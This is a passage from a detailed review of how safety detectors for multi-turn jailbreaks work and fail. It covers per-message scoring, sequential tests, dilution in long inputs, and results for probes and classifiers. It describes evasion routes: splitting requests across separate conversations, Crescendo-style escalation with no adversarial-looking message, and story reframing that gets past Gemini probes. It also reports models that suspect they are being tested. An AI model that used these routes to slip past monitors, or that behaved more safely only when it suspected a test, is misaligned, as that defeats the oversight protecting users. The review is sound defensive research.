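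Tests with Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards in place produced few successes. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker in chat conversations about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and obtained useful information for two of the dual-use ones. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits and never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and did not reveal the overall goal. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing steps. In one of the four, the pieces came from separate conversations, so a detector that reads one conversation at a time could not connect them.

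Results are hard to compare over time because Anthropic keeps changing its tests. It updated its multi-turn surveillance tests for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, introduced multi-turn election tests for Claude Opus 5 in July, and replaced its influence-operations tests for Fable 5.1 in September. The new influence tests count partial help as a failure. Anthropic reruns earlier models when it updates its tests, so comparisons within one system card are more reliable than those between cards. It also warns against comparing results across risk areas, since each has its own grading rules.

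Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the general safeguards results declined somewhat, though most rates remained very high, and he suspects that the grading rules are often wrong where the model fails. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two models suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a simulated conversation could make it look safer than it is.

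Results from different developers are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports whether GPT-6 Astra withstands all of several attempts, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI system card, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's mental health measures record only whether the model broke its policy. A reply can follow the policy and still fail to help someone in distress, so a higher score from OpenAI would not show that its model handles these conversations better.

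A fair comparison would test each company's models with the same simulated users, budgets and judges. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. They did so before GPT-5 came out, so the results do not cover either company's current flagship models.

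## Why scoring each message separately misses these attacks

Because some multi-turn attacks still work on models, services also rely on checks outside the model. A simple check scores each user message as it arrives and flags the conversation if any score passes a threshold. This ignores evidence that is visible only when the messages are read together, which in some attacks is all the evidence there is.

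### How weak evidence adds up

The likelihood ratio of a message *x* measures how strongly it points to an attack:

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | harmless conversation)

A ratio of 1 means the message is equally common in both and carries no information. Suppose a service flags messages with a ratio above 100, and each of the ten messages in an attack has a ratio of 2. None of them comes near the threshold. But if the messages are independent, their ratios multiply, so the attack as a whole has a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A check that kept a running product of the ratios would flag the attack at the seventh message, when the product reaches 128.

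Messages that are more likely in a harmless conversation lower the product. If three of the ten had a ratio of ½, the product would be only 16. A per-request check responds to the highest single score, so it would treat the two conversations alike. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no rule with the same false positive rate catches more attacks than a threshold on the likelihood ratio of the whole conversation.

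### Sequential tests

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the classical method for adding up evidence as it arrives. After each observation, the test adds the logarithm of the new ratio to a running total, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. It stops when the total passes an upper or a lower limit. If the operator accepts flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations and missing 10% of attacks, the limits correspond to combined ratios of about 900 and 0.1. The attack above would pass the upper limit at the tenth message. A conversation whose messages each have a ratio of ½ would pass the lower limit at the fourth message, and the test would declare it harmless.

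That early verdict is a problem for gradual escalation, which starts with harmless questions. Page's cumulative sum test (CUSUM), published in 1954, avoids it by never letting the total fall below zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log *L*(*x*ₙ)), with *W*₀ = 0

Consider a conversation in which ten harmless messages, each with a ratio of ½, are followed by attack messages with a ratio of 2, and the alarm is set at a combined ratio of 100. An ordinary running total must offset the ten harmless messages first, so it reaches the threshold only at the seventeenth attack message. Page's test doesn't count the harmless messages against the attack, so it reaches the threshold at the seventh.

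Factories use the same method to monitor production. Lecture slides by Bourazas contrast it with charts that use only the current measurement, which work well for large, abrupt changes but are slower to detect small, persistent ones. A per-request check also uses only the current request, so it has the same strength and weakness.

Accumulation takes time, however. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, give an approximation for the delay of Page's test when false alarms are rare:

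delay ≈ log γ / *I*

Here γ is the average number of harmless observations before a false alarm, and *I* is the average log ratio of an observation once the change has happened. With ratios of 2, the delay is about 10 messages at one false alarm per 1,000 messages, and about 20 at one per million. The successful human attacks collected by Li and colleagues averaged about five user messages, which would give a combined ratio of only 32 if each message had a ratio of 2. Accumulation helps against short attacks only if the individual messages provide stronger evidence than a ratio of 2.

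### Messages are not independent

In their simple form, both tests assume that the observations are independent. Messages in a conversation are not, because each one responds to what came before. For example, a novelist might mention poison in ten messages about a murder plot. Each mention, taken alone, might be twice as common in attacks as in harmless conversations. But after the first mention, the other nine are likely in either kind of conversation, so the true ratio for the whole conversation may be close to 2. A check that multiplies the ten ratios would get 1,024 and raise a false alarm.

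The correct calculation compares how likely each message is given all the earlier ones:

log [ P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, attack) / P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, harmless) ]

Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that Page's simple formula generally fails when observations depend on one another, so the exact test takes a lot of computation. A version that uses only a window of recent observations can still be close to optimal under certain conditions. But a scorer has to read the history to estimate these terms, so it no longer checks each request separately.

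Adding up per-message scores also works only if attack messages score higher than harmless ones on average. *SafeDream* (2026) applies Page's test to conversations on this assumption. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tried the test on harmful requests split over four turns, and the test flagged only about 12% of the successful jailbreaks.

### Lowering the threshold

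An operator could instead make the per-request check sensitive enough to catch the ten-message attack by lowering its threshold below 2. Suppose the ratio of 2 comes from a mild warning sign that appears in every attack message and, independently, in half of all harmless messages. A check that flags any message with the sign catches every attack, but it also flags 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, of harmless ten-message conversations. A check that combines the same sign across messages, flagging a conversation only if all ten contain it, still catches every attack but flags only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the harmless conversations.

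Even a much stricter per-message check is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation as it gets longer, just as repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 4.9% of harmless 50-message conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). To bring this back to 0.1%, the operator would have to cut the per-message rate to about 0.002%, and the check would then miss more attacks.

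Errors in real conversations tend to cluster. A doctor who asks about overdoses may set off the same false alarm repeatedly, while most other people never do. If the errors clustered completely, each harmless conversation would receive either 50 flags or none, and the share of harmless conversations flagged would stay at 0.1%. The true share is probably between 0.1% and 4.9%.

### When attacks are rare

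An attack can still be improbable when the likelihood ratio is high. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the check runs. A ratio of 1,024 raises them to 1,024 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%. In ten million conversations, the rule that requires ten warning signs would catch all 1,000 attacks but also raise about 9,800 false alarms.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

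| Share of conversations that are attacks | Probability of an attack at a ratio of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

The 8% in the first row comes from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which uses it as the share of malicious queries in real traffic, based on work from 2023 and 2024. That figure includes malicious queries of every kind, so multi-turn jailbreaks are presumably much rarer. The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the actual rate will differ between services.

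Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that an intrusion detection system needs a very low false alarm rate to be effective, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. The problem is still easy to underestimate, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected because of it.

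Detectors for AI systems have the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUC of 0.88 that produced about 12 false alerts for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, about 0.4% of its alerts would be real. The false alert rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult.

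Benchmarks can hide all of this because they contain so many attacks. A common measure, the F1 score, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations has an F1 score of 0.94 if half the test conversations are attacks, but about 0.02 if only one in 10,000 is. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. Their limit is 10%, though, a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed in their main comparisons.

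When a flag is right only 9% of the time, running a second check makes more sense than blocking someone. If the second check also has a likelihood ratio of 100 and its errors are independent of the first check's, the probability of an attack rises from 9% to 91%. The gain is usually smaller because two checks often make some of the same mistakes.

### When only the combination is harmful

In the extreme case, no single message contains evidence of an attack. Mishra and colleagues describe a privacy version, in which a user collects innocuous facts about a person. The person's employer, neighbourhood and daily routine may each be harmless to mention, but together they could be enough to find that person.

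Suppose a detector checks two-message conversations in which each message is one of three innocuous kinds, A, B or C. The three conversations in each row of the table are equally likely.

| Type of conversation | Possible conversations |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A then B, B then C, C then A |
| Attack | B then A, C then B, A then C |

In both rows, each kind makes up a third of the first messages and a third of the second messages. The likelihood ratio of each message is therefore 1, and multiplying the ratios also gives 1.

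A per-request check gives each kind of message a fixed score. Every attack contains the same two messages as one of the harmless conversations, in the opposite order, so the check gives both conversations the same pair of scores. If it flags A, for instance, it flags two thirds of the attacks and two thirds of the harmless conversations. No choice of scores does better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. A check that reads both messages classifies every conversation correctly, because A followed by B is harmless and A followed by C is an attack.

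*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about a message that is useful to answer in one conversation but completes something harmful in another. A model that receives only this message has to answer it with the same probability *p* in both conversations. In the paper's setup, *p* is then both the probability that the attack succeeds and the probability that the legitimate user gets help. Stopping every attack requires refusing everyone who sends the message. A service that tolerates some risk can choose a small *p*, but lowering *p* also means helping fewer legitimate users.

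Reading the last few messages does not always solve the problem, because the information that distinguishes the two conversations may be further back. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes current defences as functions of the user's latest message and the reply before it. When someone has spread a request over a longer stretch, the current turn does not contain enough information for such a defence to judge it.

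A detector may not need to store the whole conversation, however. La Malfa and colleagues show that if a harmful result has *m* pieces, it can be enough to record which have appeared, which takes one bit per piece. Working out which combinations are harmful may be harder. Twenty stored items have about a million subsets, and if knowing whether one subset is harmful doesn't help classify the others, a detector may have to test them all. But if adding information never makes a harmful collection harmless, a single test of the full collection is enough. That assumption seems a reasonable approximation for many kinds of dangerous instructions.

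It is unclear how often real attacks come close to the limiting case. La Malfa and colleagues had one model split about 40,000 harmful goals into smaller requests, and another model judged that the requests together preserved the original intent for 38.8% of the goals. The test didn't measure how innocent each request looked, so the share that also had no suspicious request may be lower. Gradual escalation usually falls in between, since its later messages tend to move closer to the forbidden subject, giving a detector at least some evidence to add up.

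### What a check on user messages never receives

A check that reads only the user's messages misses the harmful text in a Crescendo conversation because the model writes it. Each of the user's messages may be about as common in successful attacks as in harmless conversations, while a final reply with detailed instructions for something dangerous may be thousands of times more common in successful attacks. A check on the reply could then detect the attack from that reply's score alone, and it wouldn't depend on how the user phrased the request.

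Pramod and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents, which can use tools as well as write text. They argue that the attacker's message alone does no harm, because only the agent can carry it out. They therefore propose that monitors examine what the agent does, and they count a flag as a success only if it comes between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. Similarly, an output check in a chat has to stop the reply before the user can read the harmful part.

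But a reply can look harmless when a check reads it alone. It may contain innocuous words that the user has defined as substitutes for dangerous ones. This weakness led Anthropic to build its exchange classifier. A short reply such as "The second one, but use twice as much" could be cooking advice or part of a recipe for a poison, and only the earlier messages show which. And if a user asks for the parts of a harmful result one at a time, each request and its reply may be harmless on their own, so adding the latest request to the check's input would not reveal the attack.

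A check that reads the reply together with the whole conversation has the information it needs in all three cases. It can also avoid some false alarms, such as when a threatening sentence is dialogue in a story. It still cannot connect pieces that a user requests in separate conversations. From this and other theoretical limits, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) conclude in *LLM Censorship* that filtering text cannot guarantee safety without severely restricting what a model can do. They recommend adding ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

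## Why scoring the whole conversation at once can also miss them

A detector that scores the whole conversation can still miss an attack, because it reduces thousands of tokens to one score and the harmless text can outweigh a harmful part that is only a few sentences long. A detector can also look more accurate than it is if its developers tested it on harmless conversations that were too easy to recognise.

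### Averages and maximums

A probe usually scores every token and then combines the token scores into one, a step that researchers call pooling. Let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the scores of the *n* tokens, with higher scores for text that seems more harmful. The simplest choices are

- mean pooling: (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*
- maximum pooling: max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

Suppose the 40 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the detector flags any text with a mean score above 0. In a message of 100 tokens, the mean is (40 × 5 − 60) / 100 = 1.4, so the detector flags it. In a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the mean is (40 × 5 − 19,960) / 20,000, or about −0.99, which is close to the −1 of a conversation without the request. This weakening of a harmful signal by harmless text is called dilution. Here, 200 harmless tokens are enough to bring the mean to 0, so the detector no longer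 flags the text.

Maximum pooling gives 5 in both cases, so harmless text cannot dilute the request. But every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 18% for 20,000 and over 99.9% for a million. High scores tend to occur close together in real text, so the true increase is probably slower, but a threshold chosen on short messages can still be far too low for long ones.

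One compromise is to average the scores over every stretch of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. The harmful request still scores 5, because some stretches fall entirely within it. A single harmless token that scores 5 by mistake gives an average of only (5 − 9) / 10 = −0.4.

Another option is an attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more heavily than others in the average. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token counts 100 times as much as a harmless one, the weighted average for the 20,000-token conversation is about 0, right at the threshold. For a million-token conversation, it falls to about −0.98.

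Averaging over turns instead of tokens has a related limit. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it. A detector that averages per-message scores therefore cannot flag a conversation that would pass a per-request check with the same threshold. Corll instead starts with the highest message score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of user messages that match a list of suspicious phrases. The formula also adds bonuses for signs such as several kinds of phrase in one conversation. Four messages that each score 0.5 average 0.5, which is below Corll's threshold of 0.7. With the full 0.45 added, the conversation scores 0.95.

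This formula flagged 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless ones. Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories that the phrase list covers, so the detection rate is probably higher than it would be on attacks from another source.

### Text classifiers on long inputs

Dilution also affects the many safety classifiers that are language models, even though they do not explicitly average token scores. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 versions of openly available classifiers on short harmful texts placed inside harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66.1% to 14.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b held up best, falling from 83.7% to 68.9%.

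Long inputs might be hard for a classifier even without dilution. To separate the two effects, the researchers also filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell by about 18 points, compared with 51 when harmless text filled the space, so most of the loss came from dilution.

In six of the classifiers, the share of internal attention on the harmful text was also three to five times smaller at the greatest length than at the shortest. When the researchers let these classifiers process only the harmful part, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of random harmless text instead, it fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if it keeps the harmful part. Average detection also fell, from 68.7% to 27.3%, when the filler was real chatbot conversations.

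General-purpose models have the same weakness when they act as moderators. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. As the lists grew longer, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. But when they judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many, and judging many together brought the total closer to the number that were actually harmful. Surrounding text can apparently reduce false alarms while making real harm easier to miss.

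One remedy is to cut a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece and flag the input if any piece fails. With piece sizes adjusted to the input's length, this raised six classifiers' average detection of many-shot jailbreaks from 73.6% to 100%. Part of the gain came from one classifier that had caught only 10.6% of them. A classifier that is a language model can itself be vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks, and this one had followed the pattern of the invented exchanges in the prompt, so 88% of its outputs were not valid verdicts.

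Checking pieces has the same drawback as taking a maximum: each piece is another chance for a false alarm. The many-shot test contained only attacks, so it could not measure false alarms. Chen, Wu and Hu found an overall improvement on mixed data, with the F1 score rising from 64.9% to 82.0% in their main test. But harmful texts made up more than half of that data, so false alarms counted for much less than they would in a real service. Splitting the text also separates parts that are harmful only in combination.

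### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested several kinds of pooling in probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts and tested them on prompts near the model's limit of about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to requests for help with cyberattacks and to ordinary coding requests. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and a 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of a prompt that long.

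They also tested synthetic conversations. The attacks began with harmless or ambiguous cybersecurity questions and became openly malicious, while the harmless conversations covered similar subjects without becoming malicious. They set each probe's threshold using separate short prompts, and treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
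|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0% | 9.8% | 20.9% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks, as expected from averaging. The attention probe did only slightly better, missing most of them. It raised no false alarms in these results, although Kramár and colleagues describe it as prone to them on long inputs.

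MultiMax is a version of maximum pooling that applies several learned scoring rules, called heads, takes the highest token score under each one, and adds these scores up. With 20 heads, it caught every long attack but flagged most of the harmless long prompts. With fewer heads, it flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts and missed 0.4% of the attacks.

The rolling-means probe, which the researchers chose for further tests, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. On long prompts, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, but without that training, which had multiplied the cost by 22. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, produced a design that uses maximums in a similar way.

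Better pooling improved detection of multi-turn attacks much less. The rolling-means probe missed about a quarter of them, even though they ended with openly malicious requests and should have been easier to detect than Crescendo conversations. This may be partly because the training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The false alarm rates for conversations are rough, since all are multiples of 1/61 and so probably come from just 61 harmless conversations.

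The probe can also be combined with a language model in a cascade, which uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone. A cascade could also outperform Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. However, the margins of error were wide, and most of them overlapped.

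The probes did poorly against attacks designed to get past them. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as parts of stories, and used a judge to check that the answers were still harmful. The rolling-means probe missed 42.5% of these requests and Flash missed 20.7%. One probe with maximum pooling missed only 3.9%, but it flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

In a related experiment, an attacker model had up to ten tries at each request and learned after each try whether it had worked. The researchers calculated that ten independent first tries would have succeeded more often, so the feedback gave the attacker no advantage over simply trying again. They conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, although the findings have informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

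### Real and synthetic harmless conversations

A detector's results can depend as much on the harmless conversations in the test as on the attacks. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues showed this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), using GradSafe, a single-prompt detector they adapted to conversations.

GradSafe appends the word "Sure" to a prompt, as if the model had started to comply. It then computes the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the developers average the gradients from some known harmful prompts to obtain a reference direction *g*. The score of a text *x* is

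*S*(*x*) = cos(gradient for *x*, *g*),

using only the weights for which harmful and harmless prompts differ most. The calculation requires access to the weights but no generated text, so it can run before the model replies.

To apply this to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of *W* consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. With *W* = 1, this is a per-request check. They also scored all the user's messages together as one text. They left out the model's replies because they wanted to detect an attack before the model produced anything harmful.

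They compared the 537 human-written attack conversations in the MHJ dataset with two sets of harmless conversations. The first set had 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The second had 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, selected to match the attacks in length.

On Llama 3.1 8B, with windows of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. Scoring the full history produced almost the same drop, from 0.98 to 0.74. The threshold that worked best with the synthetic set had a false positive rate of 8.7% on that set and 90.9% on the real conversations.

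An operator could solve the second problem by choosing a new threshold using real conversations, but that would not improve the AUC. The three-message version caught 40% of the attacks at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives on WildChat, which is still far too many for a real service.

The synthetic set also differed from the real one in length, as most of its conversations had only two turns. A detector that takes the highest of several scores tends to score longer conversations higher, so the 0.98 may partly reflect the attacks' greater length. Sheta and colleagues also found that some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or other text that looked adversarial, and kept them in. Some of the "false" positives may therefore have been correct, but it is unlikely that 90% of the sample was adversarial.

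Even when a test uses real conversations, its result depends on how researchers select them. Corll also used WildChat to measure the 1.2% false positive rate, but kept only conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic. That removes some of the heated or sensitive conversations most likely to cause false alarms. For an operator, the safest test uses a broad sample of the service's own traffic, including conversations like these.

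### When more history helps

Adding history made GradSafe worse on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing MHJ attacks from WildChat conversations.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline on Llama to dilution. The gradients from harmless messages point in other directions and pull the combined gradient away from the reference direction. In conversations with seven or more user messages, where dilution should be worst, the AUC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full history. Three attempts to correct for the harmless context, including a reference direction built from multi-turn conversations, did worse than the simple method.

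Dilution does not explain the results on Qwen, where scoring the full history worked best. All the Qwen results are so close to chance that their ranking may mean little, but they show that the best window for one model can be the wrong choice for another. The reference direction comes from single prompts, so it may also poorly reflect how a model processes long inputs.

History clearly helped a different kind of detector. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They trained it to place harmful texts near other harmful texts and harmless ones near other harmless ones. They then grouped each kind into clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The detector compares a new text's distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, with its distance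 to the nearest harmless one, *d*ᵦ:

score = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / (exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*ᵦ/*T*))

The constant *T* determines how sharply the score reacts to a difference in distance. If the distances are equal, the score is 0.5.

They replayed 896 conversations and flagged a conversation if the score passed the threshold at any turn. The detector's accuracy was 77.23% when it received only the current user message and 89.29% when it received all the user's messages so far. With the added history, the false positive rate fell from 51.22% to 21.95%, and the share of attacks missed fell from 6.34% to 4.23%. The history prevented 108 errors, 96 of which were false alarms.

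Differences between the attacks could explain why history helped here and hurt GradSafe on Llama. The attacks that Qiu and Li used replace words with a code and spread the instructions over several messages, so a single message often can't be understood without the others. The MHJ attacks are more varied, and many contain a message that looks suspicious by itself. In those cases, the rest of the conversation mainly adds text that makes the suspicious message harder to detect.

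Qiu and Li's training also matched their test much more closely. They adapted their encoder to other examples from the same dataset and chose the threshold on complete prompts. A conversation's history looks more like those prompts as it grows, while an isolated message does not resemble them. This could explain many of the false alarms on single messages. GradSafe was not prepared for conversations in this way. It was also tested on real harmless conversations, while Qiu and Li took their harmless examples from the same specialised dataset as the attacks.

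The measures differ too. Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of conversations. Attacks made up 63.39% of the test conversations, so flagging every conversation would have given 63.39% accuracy. A standard classifier built on the same encoder did flag every conversation, with or without history.

Repeated checking also produces more false positives. When Qiu and Li scored single-prompt versions of the same test examples once, the false positive rate was 10.98%, half the rate for the conversations with history. But the single check missed more attacks, 9.86% of them.

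### Whether some message has to look adversarial

Taking the highest score in a conversation works only if at least one of the scored texts looks suspicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *vLLM Semantic Router*, which describes their open-source software that directs requests to different language models and can block suspected jailbreaks. They argue that in gradual escalation, "the attacker must include at least one semantically adversarial turn" to steer the model.

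Their method compares each user message *m* with stored examples of jailbreaks and of ordinary requests. Its score is the similarity to the closest jailbreak minus the similarity to the closest ordinary request:

δ(*m*) = max cos(*m*, jailbreak examples) − max cos(*m*, ordinary examples)

The conversation's score is the highest δ(*m*) among the user's messages, and the default threshold is 0.10. If three messages score −0.20, 0.04 and 0.08, the conversation scores 0.08 and passes.

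With a single threshold, the method cannot catch an attack in which every message scores below that threshold, though Liu and colleagues also describe this as one of its uses. The highest of several scores below 0.10 is also below 0.10. Because an earlier high score still counts, the method can flag a conversation whose latest message looks innocent, but it does not combine evidence across messages. By the earlier definition, it is still a per-request check, applied again to every message in the history.

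The results from Sheta and colleagues indirectly test the assumption, because GradSafe with *W* = 1 also takes the highest score of any single user message. The assumption holds reasonably well for the human-written MHJ attacks, where the AUC was 0.81 overall and about 0.90 for attacks that relied on injected instructions or on framing the request in a particular way.

Scoring the whole conversation at once fails to detect Crescendo attacks. Sheta and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B for 200 harmful goals and confirmed 149 successes. The other 51 runs stopped because of a technical limit, so they do not show that the model resisted. The AUC for distinguishing the successful attacks from the harmless WildChat conversations was 0.50 with single messages, 0.31 with windows of three and 0.32 with the full history. When more than one message was scored together, the successful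 attacks therefore tended to score lower than the harmless conversations.

Length may have contributed to the low figure for three-message windows. The successful attacks averaged about three user messages. Many of the harmless conversations were longer, which gave them more chances to produce a high score. But the full-history method scores each conversation only once and did almost as badly. Sheta and colleagues found that the Crescendo messages used neutral, formal language and rarely stated the harmful request, while some real users wrote about sensitive or emotional subjects. Flagging low scores instead would not help, because the detector would then miss the MHJ attacks.

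Llama Guard 3 did even worse under the same conditions. Its AUC for the successful Crescendo attacks was 0.14 with single messages and 0.19 with the full history, and it caught none of them at a 10% false positive rate. For the MHJ attacks, its AUC was only 0.44 to 0.45. These results suggest that its categories of harmful content are of little use when the user never writes anything harmful. They do not show how well Llama Guard works in normal use, because it received only the user's messages here and its developers designed it to check replies as well.

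Corll reports a similar failure. The phrase-matching formula detected none of the attacks in a separate set of Crescendo-style conversations, because the messages contained none of the phrases on its list. Corll regards such attacks as out of scope and excludes them from the main results.

None of these experiments used the router's scoring method, so comparing Crescendo messages with stored jailbreaks might still reveal something the other detectors missed. But the router's example patterns include commands to ignore previous instructions, which a Crescendo attacker doesn't need to write. The successful attacks suggest that an attacker can steer a model without sending any message that looks adversarial by itself.

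## Detectors that track a conversation turn by turn

A detector can also process a conversation turn by turn and keep a compact record of what came before. Researchers described three such designs in 2026, which differ mainly in what they record. The reported results are good, but some depend heavily on the test conversations, and most do not show whether the detector raised an alarm before the harmful reply.

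### What each detector keeps

| | DeepContext | Zscaler's detector | Three-signal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Each user message | Up to 24 recent turns from both sides | Each user message and reply |
| State | A list of 2,048 numbers | A summary of each turn | Starting topic, facts disclosed so far, recent refusals |
| Update | Blends the new message into the list | Compares all the summaries | Recalculates three signals |
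| Output | Probability of an attack after each message | Probability of an attack for the conversation | Risk score after each turn |

DeepContext comes from Albrethsen and colleagues at Highflame, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. A small language model converts each user message into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which feeds its own previous output back in as input, then updates its memory *h*:

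*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ · *c*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is a proposed new memory, computed from the latest message and the old memory, and *z*ₜ determines how much of it to adopt. The formula applies separately to each number in the memory. For example, if a number is 0.2, its proposed value is 0.8 and *z*ₜ is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The memory works somewhat like the running total in a sequential test, except that the network learns from examples what to add up.

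The final classifier receives both the memory and the numbers for the latest message, so that a long harmless history does not hide a blatant request. Because the memory has a fixed size, each message takes about the same amount of computation regardless of the conversation's length. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds per message. But they describe an encoder that takes only the user's messages, so DeepContext would not receive the harmful text that the model writes in a Crescendo conversation.

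Hu and colleagues, at the security company Zscaler, use an encoder to convert each message, from the user or the assistant, into a separate summary of 768 numbers. A second network compares the summaries and can also use the individual words of any turn. When the researchers replaced this network with a simple average of the summaries, the share of attacks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%.

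Encoding the turns separately saves a lot of computation. The detector uses at most 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens. If every token attended to every other, each layer of the encoder would process 6,144², or about 38 million, pairs. Encoding each turn separately reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and comparing the summaries adds relatively few.

These limits also remove information. The limit of 256 tokens per turn is roughly 190 English words, so the detector may never receive a request at the end of a long message or the harmful part of a long reply. It would lose nearly all of a many-shot jailbreak sent as one message. Replies count as turns, so the 24-turn limit covers only about 12 user messages, and a longer conversation would lose the opening that set up a role-play. The test conversations averaged 9.3 turns and about 2,000 tokens, so these limits probably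 mattered less there than they would in long working sessions.

Mishra and colleagues track three quantities that an operator can interpret:

- **Topic drift** is 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*ₜ), where *e*₀ represents the user's stated purpose and *e*ₜ the current state of the conversation.
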